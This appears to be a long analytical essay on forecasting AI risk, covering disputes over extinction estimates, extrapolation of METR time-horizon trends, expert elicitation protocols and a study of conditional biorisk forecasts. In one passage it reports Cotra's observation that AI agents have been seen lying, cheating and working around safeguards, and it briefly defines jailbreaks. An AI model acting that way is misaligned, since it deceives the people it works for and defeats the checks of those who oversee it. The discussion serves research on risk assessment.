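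The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which experts and superforecasters (generalists with an unusually good record in scored tournaments) spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

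Other surveys show an even wider spread. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Estimates depend almost as much on the wording of the question as on the choice of expert. In a survey of college graduates quoted by titotal, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5%. When the researchers gave people from the same sample the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X", the median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of 750,000.

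Close agreement among estimates doesn't necessarily make them reliable. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models from 33 developers gave a median of 10%, with nine in ten of their estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human researchers' answers to the same question had ranged from 0% to 100%. The models have no evidence about the future that people lack, and their agreement may only mean they learned from the same published guesses.

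One good reply to the objection that these estimates only express feelings is that a subjective probability is not meant to be a frequency. According to *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), risk scientists often recommend subjective probabilities when the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and read them as statements of what an assessor believes on the available evidence. The assessor can give a range, such as 25% to 50%, to avoid false precision.

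Hickman argues that refusing to give a number hides a judgment without removing it. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. To say that, they must have compared two risks, so a reader can reasonably ask how large they think each one is and how sure they are. Words for likelihood are also vague. When a researcher asked 23 NATO officers what common ones meant to them, their answers varied widely. But numbers can mislead too. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, which bewildered experts.

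Hickman is right that everyone in this debate relies on estimates, including those who refuse to write them down, but that doesn't make the estimates good. If people change their answers by a factor of 750,000 when someone rephrases the question, writing the answer down mainly helps others see how little supports it. That is still useful, particularly when the alternative is an official acting on the same guess without disclosing it.

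### Why a track record doesn't settle it

We trust some weather forecasters because of their record of being right, even if we don't follow their models. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't make up for an unexplained estimate of extinction risk in the same way. Skill at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting something so different, and nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction. They add that ordinary scoring barely penalizes forecasters for exaggerating rare risks.

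They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so may say 1% when the truth is one in a million. The first is better by construction, but only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and even there the second forecaster loses very little. With a floor of ε, the average gap between their scores is of order ε² under the logarithmic rule, which scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. It is of order ε³ under the Brier score, which squares the error. Luck creates much larger differences, and the number of forecasts needed to see through it grows as one over the square of the gap:

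- logarithmic rule: 1/ε⁴, or about a hundred million forecasts when ε = 0.01
- Brier score: 1/ε⁶, or about a trillion

A forecasting tournament could catch people who exaggerate rare risks in general, provided that someone wrote enough questions about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that systematic exaggeration of such risks is "simply empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong. Their example requires so many questions because the two forecasters answer different ones, with probabilities spread over the whole range from 0 to 100%. If both answer the same questions, all with a true probability below 1%, the logarithmic scoring rule will usually separate them after roughly a thousand. But a tournament couldn't show that forecasters' skill on those questions carries over to AI.

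The evidence since 2024 mostly supports them on that last point. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has scored the 38 of its 172 questions that now have answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on these short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with participants' views on long-term risks. The most and least accurate quarters of participants did not differ noticeably in how much they feared extinction.

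The same results cast doubt on another part of the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if we trust any of these estimates, it should be those of the forecasting experts, and that there are many reasons to suspect the estimates are too high. For instance, people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the logarithmic scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens. titotal adds a kind of false modesty as another reason. Someone who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and cautiously gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption within 50 years is about 700 times above the scientific estimate. But on four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, while the experts in the field had given 24.6%. The superforecasters gave 2.3% to an AI reaching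 gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened. Faster progress doesn't prove that extinction is more likely, but the superforecasters were so surprised by the technology that they aren't obvious authorities on its dangers.

### Reasons that citizens can contest

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that governments shouldn't base policy on unreliable estimates also depends on a premise about what a state owes its citizens. A private investor may act on a hunch, but a state that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and in a liberal democracy it should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The need for an explanation is greater when the burden falls unevenly, as it would on the companies and researchers who depend on open models. A forecaster's reputation can't replace that explanation, because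 it gives citizens no reasoning to dispute.

Secrecy makes risk harder to estimate even when evidence exists. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway. Citizens can read the conclusion but can't check how METR reached it.

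An early commenter on the essay asked how, if nobody could estimate the risk, its writers could be confident that restrictions were unnecessary and would probably make matters worse. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology we couldn't be confident of surviving would justify urgent research and precautions.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the objection by arguing that the burden of proof is asymmetrical: those who want the state to restrict freedom have to justify their estimates, while those who want it to do nothing don't. This principle is defensible, but it concerns liberty, and people can reject it even if they fully accept the argument about reference classes. When a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model, it imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and they may reasonably demand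 a justification too. The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk, since that claim needs as much evidence as its opposite. But it doesn't justify any particular estimate or undermine the milder advice that governments should prefer policies that do good across a wide range of estimates.

Ajeya Cotra worries much more about extinction than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but defends part of their position in *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra compares science to a court. Courts exclude rumours even when they are informative, and science likewise admits only certain kinds of evidence, which makes it slow but lets people with very different starting points agree. Cotra expects that governments that relaxed this standard would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI thoughtfully.

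Speculative estimates can still be right. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human emissions of carbon dioxide would warm the planet, about eighty years before scientists reached a rough consensus. Cotra thinks a similar delay could be fatal with AI, because the technology changes faster than researchers can study it. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which AI tools from early that year seemed to slow experienced programmers down slightly. When researchers tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they did not want to do their usual tasks without AI.

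Cotra nevertheless hopes that scientists can agree on enough in time to support serious technical standards. Many things that were once speculation have now been observed. AI agents exist, developers connect them to the internet, and there are thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating or working around safeguards. This seems the most useful of the replies, because Cotra accepts that governments need evidence that can be challenged and looks for ways to produce it faster. The reply doesn't cover what to do if the evidence doesn't arrive in time.

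### Nearer and narrower forecasts

Most decisions about a particular model don't depend on the probability of extinction, and the argument is much weaker for nearer, more specific questions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores or economic effects, because these occur often enough for forecasters to build a relevant track record.

Forecasts of AI progress have a mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a median forecast for the end of 2025 of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the best score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Forecasting a little further ahead was much harder. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected,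 but it reached 94% by September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that as late as the summer of 2026, leading forecasters, human and AI, saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics that year. Todd notes that OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September.

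These errors are large, but they were discovered within months. By the end of 2025, Todd had identified two causes, and made better forecasts afterwards. One cause was a habit of forecasting midway between an older, slower trend and a newer one. Someone whose estimate of the probability of extinction is wrong by a factor of a thousand doesn't get this kind of correction.

However, a milestone defined narrowly enough for anyone to verify may be a poor guide to harm. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040, where forecasters put the probability at 96%. The question defines a match by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the estimate but think this definition makes it nearly useless for policy.

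Comparing two policies also avoids a difficulty that another reader of the essay raised. We can estimate the danger from asteroids as if nobody tried to deflect them, and then estimate how much deflection would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because developers routinely try to make their products controllable, and it is unrealistic to imagine them improving AI without doing so. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless here, but that follows only for a single figure meant to describe "the risk from AI". It doesn't apply to the previous section's comparison of the risk with and without publication of the weights, because ordinary safety work continues in both cases.

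Forecasters can check only some parts of their answers to those questions. By the end of 2027 everyone will know whether a trial found the stated uplift, and forecasters who predicted it badly can find out why. Past attacks give some evidence about the chance of a deadly attack afterwards, but forecasters will get almost no feedback on their estimates of it. Three years without such an attack would favour a yearly risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by less than 1.04 to 1.

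## Forecasting what future systems will be able to do

Whether a trial finds a large uplift by the end of 2027 depends first on what models will be able to do by then. This is the easiest part of the estimate to forecast, because past models have left a long series of test results and new models add to it every few months. A forecaster can work in five steps:

1. Choose an indicator, meaning a measurable ability as close as possible to the harm in question.
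2. Fit a trend to its past values.
3. Project the trend to the date that matters for the decision, with a range.
4. Name the events that would break the trend.
5. Set a date for revising the forecast.

### Choosing an indicator

The simplest indicator is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored from 0 to 100%. A benchmark can test skills closely tied to the harm, so a regulator worried about hacking can follow scores on security exercises. But benchmarks soon become too easy. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out that nobody can forecast scores for the AIs of 2035, because tests hard enough to challenge them don't exist yet. Low scores are also easy to misread. Todd traced some poor forecasts to treating a rise from 2% to 4% like one from 10% to 12%, when on a logarithmic curve it is as large as one from 10% to 20%.

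METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses the length of tasks instead. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, averages their successful times, and then runs the model on the same tasks. It fits a curve of this form:

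P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × 0.25^(1/β), or h/4 if β is 1.

A model with a two-hour time horizon still fails at many two-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, so the measure is more relevant to hacking than to biological weapons. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the length of the horizon varied widely between them.

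The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number per model. It uses a method from educational testing, in which each benchmark has a difficulty, each model has a capability, and the model's expected score depends on the gap between the two. The index can therefore keep tracking progress after models have mastered the older benchmarks. However, it is a less direct measure of any particular harm, since a model could gain several points by improving at mathematics without getting any better at virology.

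Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, as a thermometer does, so nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially or stalling. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives an example. For AI models, tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard as tasks that take 30 minutes, but beyond that, difficulty rises steadily with length. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Forecasting is still possible, but this is a reason to forecast a specific ability, such as completing a specified attack in a test network, rather than "twice as much capability".

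Expert panels can forecast things that have no past data and can account for developments that trends don't yet reflect, such as a new training method. But their members may share the same bias, and a number given without reasoning is hard to check. A sensible compromise is to give the panel the fitted trend and ask members to explain any departure from it.

### How fast the range widens

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. How fast the frontier was growing depended on where the trend began. The horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. A forecaster can project each rate with

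h(T) = h(0) × 2^(T/d)

where T is the number of days ahead and d the doubling time.

| After November 2025 | Doubling in 196 days | Doubling in 131 days | Doubling in 89 days | Range with measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10 hours | 14 hours | 22 hours | 5 to 51 hours |
| 12 months | 19 hours | 37 hours | 93 hours | 10 to 212 hours |
| 36 months | 250 hours | 1,800 hours | 28,000 hours | 140 to 64,000 hours |

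The last column combines the low end of METR's interval with the slowest growth and the high end with the fastest. The top of the range is about 9 times the bottom after six months, 21 times after a year and 475 times after three years. Even without measurement error, the three-year forecast runs from about six weeks to fourteen years of human work. The last column's range is somewhat too wide, because the two inputs are unlikely to both be at their extremes, but it also assumes that growth stays within rates already seen.

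For the first eleven months, uncertainty about the starting point contributes more to the range than uncertainty about the growth rate does. A regulator with a decision six months away should therefore pay for better tests of today's models, though these would help much less with a decision three years away.

Other analyses also find that the growth rate is more certain than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied METR's method to a different benchmark and found a doubling time of 4.8 months, close to METR's rate since 2023. But it estimated a horizon of 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared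 with METR's estimate of about 12. The choice of tasks affects the growth rate more than errors in the human completion times do. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a real forecast from the same starting point that became outdated within weeks. On January 14, 2026, Cotra gave a median horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and Cotra had added a few hours in case the recent, faster trend continued. Opus 4.6 then came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. That was above the table's fastest projection for that date, which was just under 10 hours. But the estimate's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to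 66 hours, so the result was compatible with all three growth rates.

By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. All three of the table's central projections for November 2026 are above that limit, so those tasks could not have shown which was right. METR has since changed the tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates the measurements, which now include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Forecasters should therefore plan for changes in the tests as well as in the trend, and test some models on both the old and new tasks so that the two series can be joined.

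### What would break the trend

The clearest break in the trend so far came in 2024 with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress from about then on three of its four metrics. The exception was an index built from WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that developers had not trained their models for such conditions. If so, a regulator can't assume that faster progress in coding extends to harmful capabilities that developers have no reason to train for.

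A break in the trend may also reflect a change at one company. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The frontier did not end up moving four times as fast as before, but an observer might conclude that the whole industry had doubled its speed twice, because each company was setting the frontier after its own speed-up.

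EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate of the later speed-up. METR thought that AI had probably caused much of it by helping with Anthropic's research, but had no decisive evidence. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was late in adopting the large-scale reinforcement learning that had sped up OpenAI. If AI assistance is the cause, better models should make progress faster still, whereas if the training method is the cause, progress may continue at the new rate.

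The sharpest apparent break in trend is in pretraining loss, which began falling about seven times as fast. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards.

Making a capability forecast seven times faster for this reason would be a mistake. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, because nearly all the progress in that period came from later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Anyone who relied on loss alone would have missed most of the progress from 2023 to 2025.

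The discrepancy now runs the other way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of December 5 on why loss has broken its trend while two capability indices have not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output. The discrepancy could also come from a measurement problem, since OpenAI's test sample was small, though Mowshowitz doubts this. The catch-up that gw proposed would explain a temporary acceleration in loss but not why it didn't show up in the indices. For now, the loss figures are a good reason to extend the top of the forecast range and revise the forecast early.

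A slowdown is harder to anticipate from the data. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. But the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential, and small differences there lead to very different estimates of where growth will stop. Forecasters therefore have to look beyond the curve for things that could cause a slowdown, such as a shortage of computing power or an agreement among developers to slow down.

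### The record since early 2025

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that most people had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts did so to a lesser extent. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that treating their predictions for the next six months as predictions for the next six to 18 months would have worked well.

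| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
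| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion, at Anthropic |

Forecasts about mathematics were even further off. The median answer in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026. Todd had expected new ideas to be much harder for models than difficult problems with known answers, and partly for that reason had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

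Superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament also underestimated AI progress, and models reached a virology benchmark years before experts expected.

Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the frontier companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Events have moved at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, although its revenue figure was too low. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours.

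### Correcting the next forecast

A forecaster who has underestimated the pace of progress several times should expect faster progress next time, and it makes sense to apply that correction to the rate. If past milestones arrived in two-thirds of the time a panel expected, a milestone it now expects in 24 months should get a central estimate of 16 months. For an exponential trend, this means cutting the doubling time by a third, which is about the difference between the 196-day and 131-day columns above. The correction raises the six-month projection from 10 hours to 14, and the three-year projection from 250 hours to 1,800. An error in the correction also grows with the length of the forecast, so a record of six-month forecasts is weak support for correcting a three-year one.

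The six misses are also weaker evidence than six independent misses would be, because most of these forecasts covered the same 18 months and depended on the same few companies. A single unforeseen cause, such as the success of reinforcement learning, could have made all of them too low. If it did, the misses are closer to one observation than to six, and the cause may not recur.

Forecasters also learn from their errors. By the end of 2025, Todd had already stopped forecasting midway between the old trend and the new one, so anyone who now speeds up Todd's new forecasts because the old ones were slow will count the same evidence twice. Applying the same correction to every forecast would also have made some of them worse, such as the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right.

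The correction therefore has to depend on the forecaster and the type of question. It should probably be larger for superforecasters who haven't changed their methods than for specialists who have, and it should go in the opposite direction for company leaders. Raising the upper end of the range by more than the central estimate allows for another surprise without assuming one will happen.

Frequent revision reduces the damage from a bad correction. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, a six-month-old starting value is too low by a factor of four. A regulator could revise the forecast every three months, or sooner if a new model's result falls outside the stated range.

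### From capability to harm

Even an accurate capability forecast leaves much of the risk unknown. Once scores on a benchmark are near the maximum, it is no longer useful for distinguishing between models. Two models that both score 95% on a hacking test may differ greatly in how well they can attack a real network, and a regulator who follows only the score will think progress has stopped when it may have continued.

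Tests are also more clearly defined than real work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear goals that a computer can check. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers reviewed AI agents' code after it had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests, and would have rejected about half of it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a similar weakness in judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

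The gap between benchmark trends and performance in real work may be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated 80% horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. These figures concern research inside AI companies, so they don't directly measure what a criminal could do. But an attacker's work is also messy, so a regulator who converts a benchmark trend into an attack rate will probably overstate the risk unless the attack closely resembles the benchmark tasks.

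The same forecasters who underestimated capabilities were mostly right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. An ability can arrive early and still take much longer to have consequences, because people and organisations first have to put it to use. To misuse a model, a person needs access to it, the intention to cause harm and any practical skill the model can't supply.

A lack of practical skill can limit how much a model adds to risk. Suppose an attack requires a correct plan and successful laboratory work, and a group has a 50% chance of the first and a 2% chance of the second. Its overall chance of success is 1%. A model that guarantees a correct plan raises this only to 2%, however high its test scores. A model that doesn't improve the plan but raises the chance of successful laboratory work to 10% brings the overall chance to 5%. The best indicator of added risk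 therefore tracks the step where most attempts fail. In this example that step is laboratory work, which a laboratory trial can measure more directly than a written test.

Capability is also only one of several factors in AI models' forecasts of catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four models gave a median forecast of 176 for the highest ECI score in March 2027. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42. That would raise the group's median from 0.47% to about 0.67%. The four models' estimates for 2050 differed by a factor of five.

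Risk can also rise when the best models haven't improved. If a developer publishes the weights of a model as capable as last year's best closed model, measures of frontier capability don't change, but many more people can use those abilities without safeguards. A forecast of the best available score should therefore also estimate when people outside the developers' control will have a model that good.

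## Asking experts and AI models for conditional forecasts

There are no past cases of an AI model helping someone start an epidemic, so nobody can extrapolate the chance of it from a model's test scores. Regulators have to rely on judgment for that part of the estimate, and they can now ask AI models as well as experts. The most useful answers are conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if a stated event happens, such as an AI matching expert virologists on a test.

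### Running an elicitation

An ordinary meeting is a poor way to collect estimates. The first or most senior person to speak tends to pull the others toward their number, and people who have misread the question may never find out. Structured expert elicitation reduces both problems by having experts answer before they hear from anyone else. In the Delphi method, experts submit anonymous estimates with their reasons, the organisers circulate the results, and the experts revise their answers over one or more rounds, usually without meeting.

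The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi procedure that includes a discussion. Hemming, in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, gives the steps in this order:

1. The organisers recruit a diverse group of experts.
2. Each expert studies the problem independently and gives a private, anonymous estimate.
3. The organisers combine the estimates and show the experts how their own answers compare.
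4. A facilitator leads a discussion.
5. Each expert gives a second anonymous estimate, and the organisers combine these into the result.

*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* recommends asking experts for the lowest plausible value of each quantity, then the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. The best guess comes third because people who start with it tend to draw too narrow a range around it. The experts then discuss their estimates, which helps them find out that they have read a question differently or that a colleague knows something they don't. Afterward, each expert privately makes a second estimate. They don't have to agree, and they can keep a minority view without defending it in public.

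*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the procedure on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups and scored their answers once the events had occurred. Pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than individual ones, and the second round improved both. This is good evidence for the procedure, although ecologists forecasting reef conditions have far more past data than anyone forecasting an AI-enabled attack.

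Roger Cooke's classical method weights experts by how well they do on test questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. Over 20 questions, about two of the true answers should fall outside the expert's ranges. An expert who misses eight is overconfident and gets little or no weight. Among experts whose ranges are reliable, those with narrower ranges get more weight. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, by Soares, Colson and colleagues, compares this method with IDEA, modified Delphi and two other protocols for use in healthcare.

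Relevant test questions are hard to find for AI catastrophes. Organisers can ask about next year's benchmark scores, but in the 2022 tournament short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a laboratory trial and the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median outbreak forecast was 0.3% for the whole group and 0.18% for the 15 who predicted the trial best. That difference is small compared with the spread of the group's forecasts, the middle half of which ran from 0.005% to 1%, so weighting by performance would have resolved little of the disagreement.

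Organisers also have to decide which conditions to ask about. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a method in which experts propose future events and arrange them in a simplified network by how much each would change the final forecast. A good condition must be reasonably likely as well as important. A regulator who watches for an event with a one-in-a-million chance of happening will almost certainly learn nothing, even if the event would multiply the risk by 100.

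### Combining the answers

Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of an attack at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.3%, the mean is 2.3%, and the geometric mean (the fifth root of the product of the five numbers) is 0.31%. The table shows how each changes when one expert's answer changes.

| | Median | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five experts | 0.3% | 2.3% | 0.31% |
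| Without the expert who said 10% | 0.2% | 0.35% | 0.13% |
| With 0.01% changed to 0.0001% | 0.3% | 2.3% | 0.12% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest answer, which contributes 2 of its 2.3 percentage points. The geometric mean is more sensitive to very low answers, and a single answer of zero makes it zero. The median is robust because extreme answers hardly change it, but for the same reason it barely reflects the view of an expert who has good reason to be alarmed.

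The best choice depends on why the experts disagree. If they hold five different theories, one of which is right, and we can't tell which, the mean is the right probability. Similarly, if you draw a coin at random from a bag of unevenly weighted coins, its chance of landing heads is the average of the chances for all the coins. But if all five experts are interpreting the same evidence and make errors that multiply, the 10% is probably a large error, and the median or geometric mean is better. Disagreements about AI probably involve some of each.

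The choice of method can change the policy. If the attack would kill 100,000 people, the median implies 300 expected deaths a year and the mean about 2,300. A rule that requires action at 1% would take effect if the regulator used the mean, but not if it used either of the other two methods. The regulator should therefore choose the method before seeing the answers, and publish all five answers.

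When a panel estimates marginal risk, the increase in its median forecast can differ from the increase that its typical member expects. For example, a new ability might raise one expert's estimate from 0.1% to 0.2%, another's from 0.3% to 1.5% and a third's from 1% to 1.6%. The panel's median rises by 1.2 percentage points, from 0.3% to 1.5%, but the individual increases are 0.1, 1.2 and 0.6 points, with a median of 0.6. Organisers should therefore subtract each expert's baseline from that expert's conditional forecast before combining the results.

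### The 2025 biorisk study

The best-known conditional forecasts of AI risk come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, 27 of whom had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work, and 22 generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. All of them estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again under thirteen hypothetical AI evaluation results, assuming each evaluation had taken place in the first quarter of 2026.

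| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and on synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The generalists gave similar answers. An increase from 0.3% to 1.5%, or 1.2 percentage points, adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, because each epidemic in question would kill at least 100,000 people.

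The two middle rows are hard to reconcile. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus, it would have removed one of the main practical obstacles to an attack, whereas a high score on a troubleshooting test only suggests that it might. Yet the experts' median risk forecast was higher for the test result (1.5%) than for the virus result (1.25%). They may have taken the score as a sign of much broader ability, including the ability to help trained scientists. Or their answers may be too imprecise for such a small gap to mean anything. The second explanation seems at least as likely, which is a reason to use the study to estimate the rough size of an effect and not to rank capabilities.

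The last row assumes two safeguards. Developers keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Major economies also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and look for suspicious orders. Together these measures remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points of risk that the capability adds, or about nine-tenths. They also bring the risk close to the baseline in a milder scenario, in which AI enables only 10% of non-experts to succeed. This may be the study's most useful result for regulators, because it compares two policies at the same level of capability. But the 0.4% assumes that nobody publishes the weights of a model this capable, so regulators can't use it to justify relying on DNA screening alone after an open release.

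### When the condition came true early

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then gave the test to teams of virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached the level of the top team by April 2025. Most of the experts were therefore wrong by at least five years about a test in their own field.

It is tempting to conclude that the experts' estimate of the risk is now 1.5%. The laws of probability support that only if they learned nothing else from the result. An unconditional forecast is an average over the worlds in which the condition holds and those in which it doesn't:

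P(epidemic) = p × P(epidemic if AI matches the team) + (1 − p) × P(epidemic if it doesn't)

Here p is the chance that AI matches the team by early 2026. If the left side is 0.3% and the risk in the first case is 1.5%, p can be at most 20%, because above that the first term alone would exceed the total. If p is 10%, the risk without a match is about 0.17%. A single expert who gave these forecasts would therefore have to think a match unlikely, as most of the panel did.

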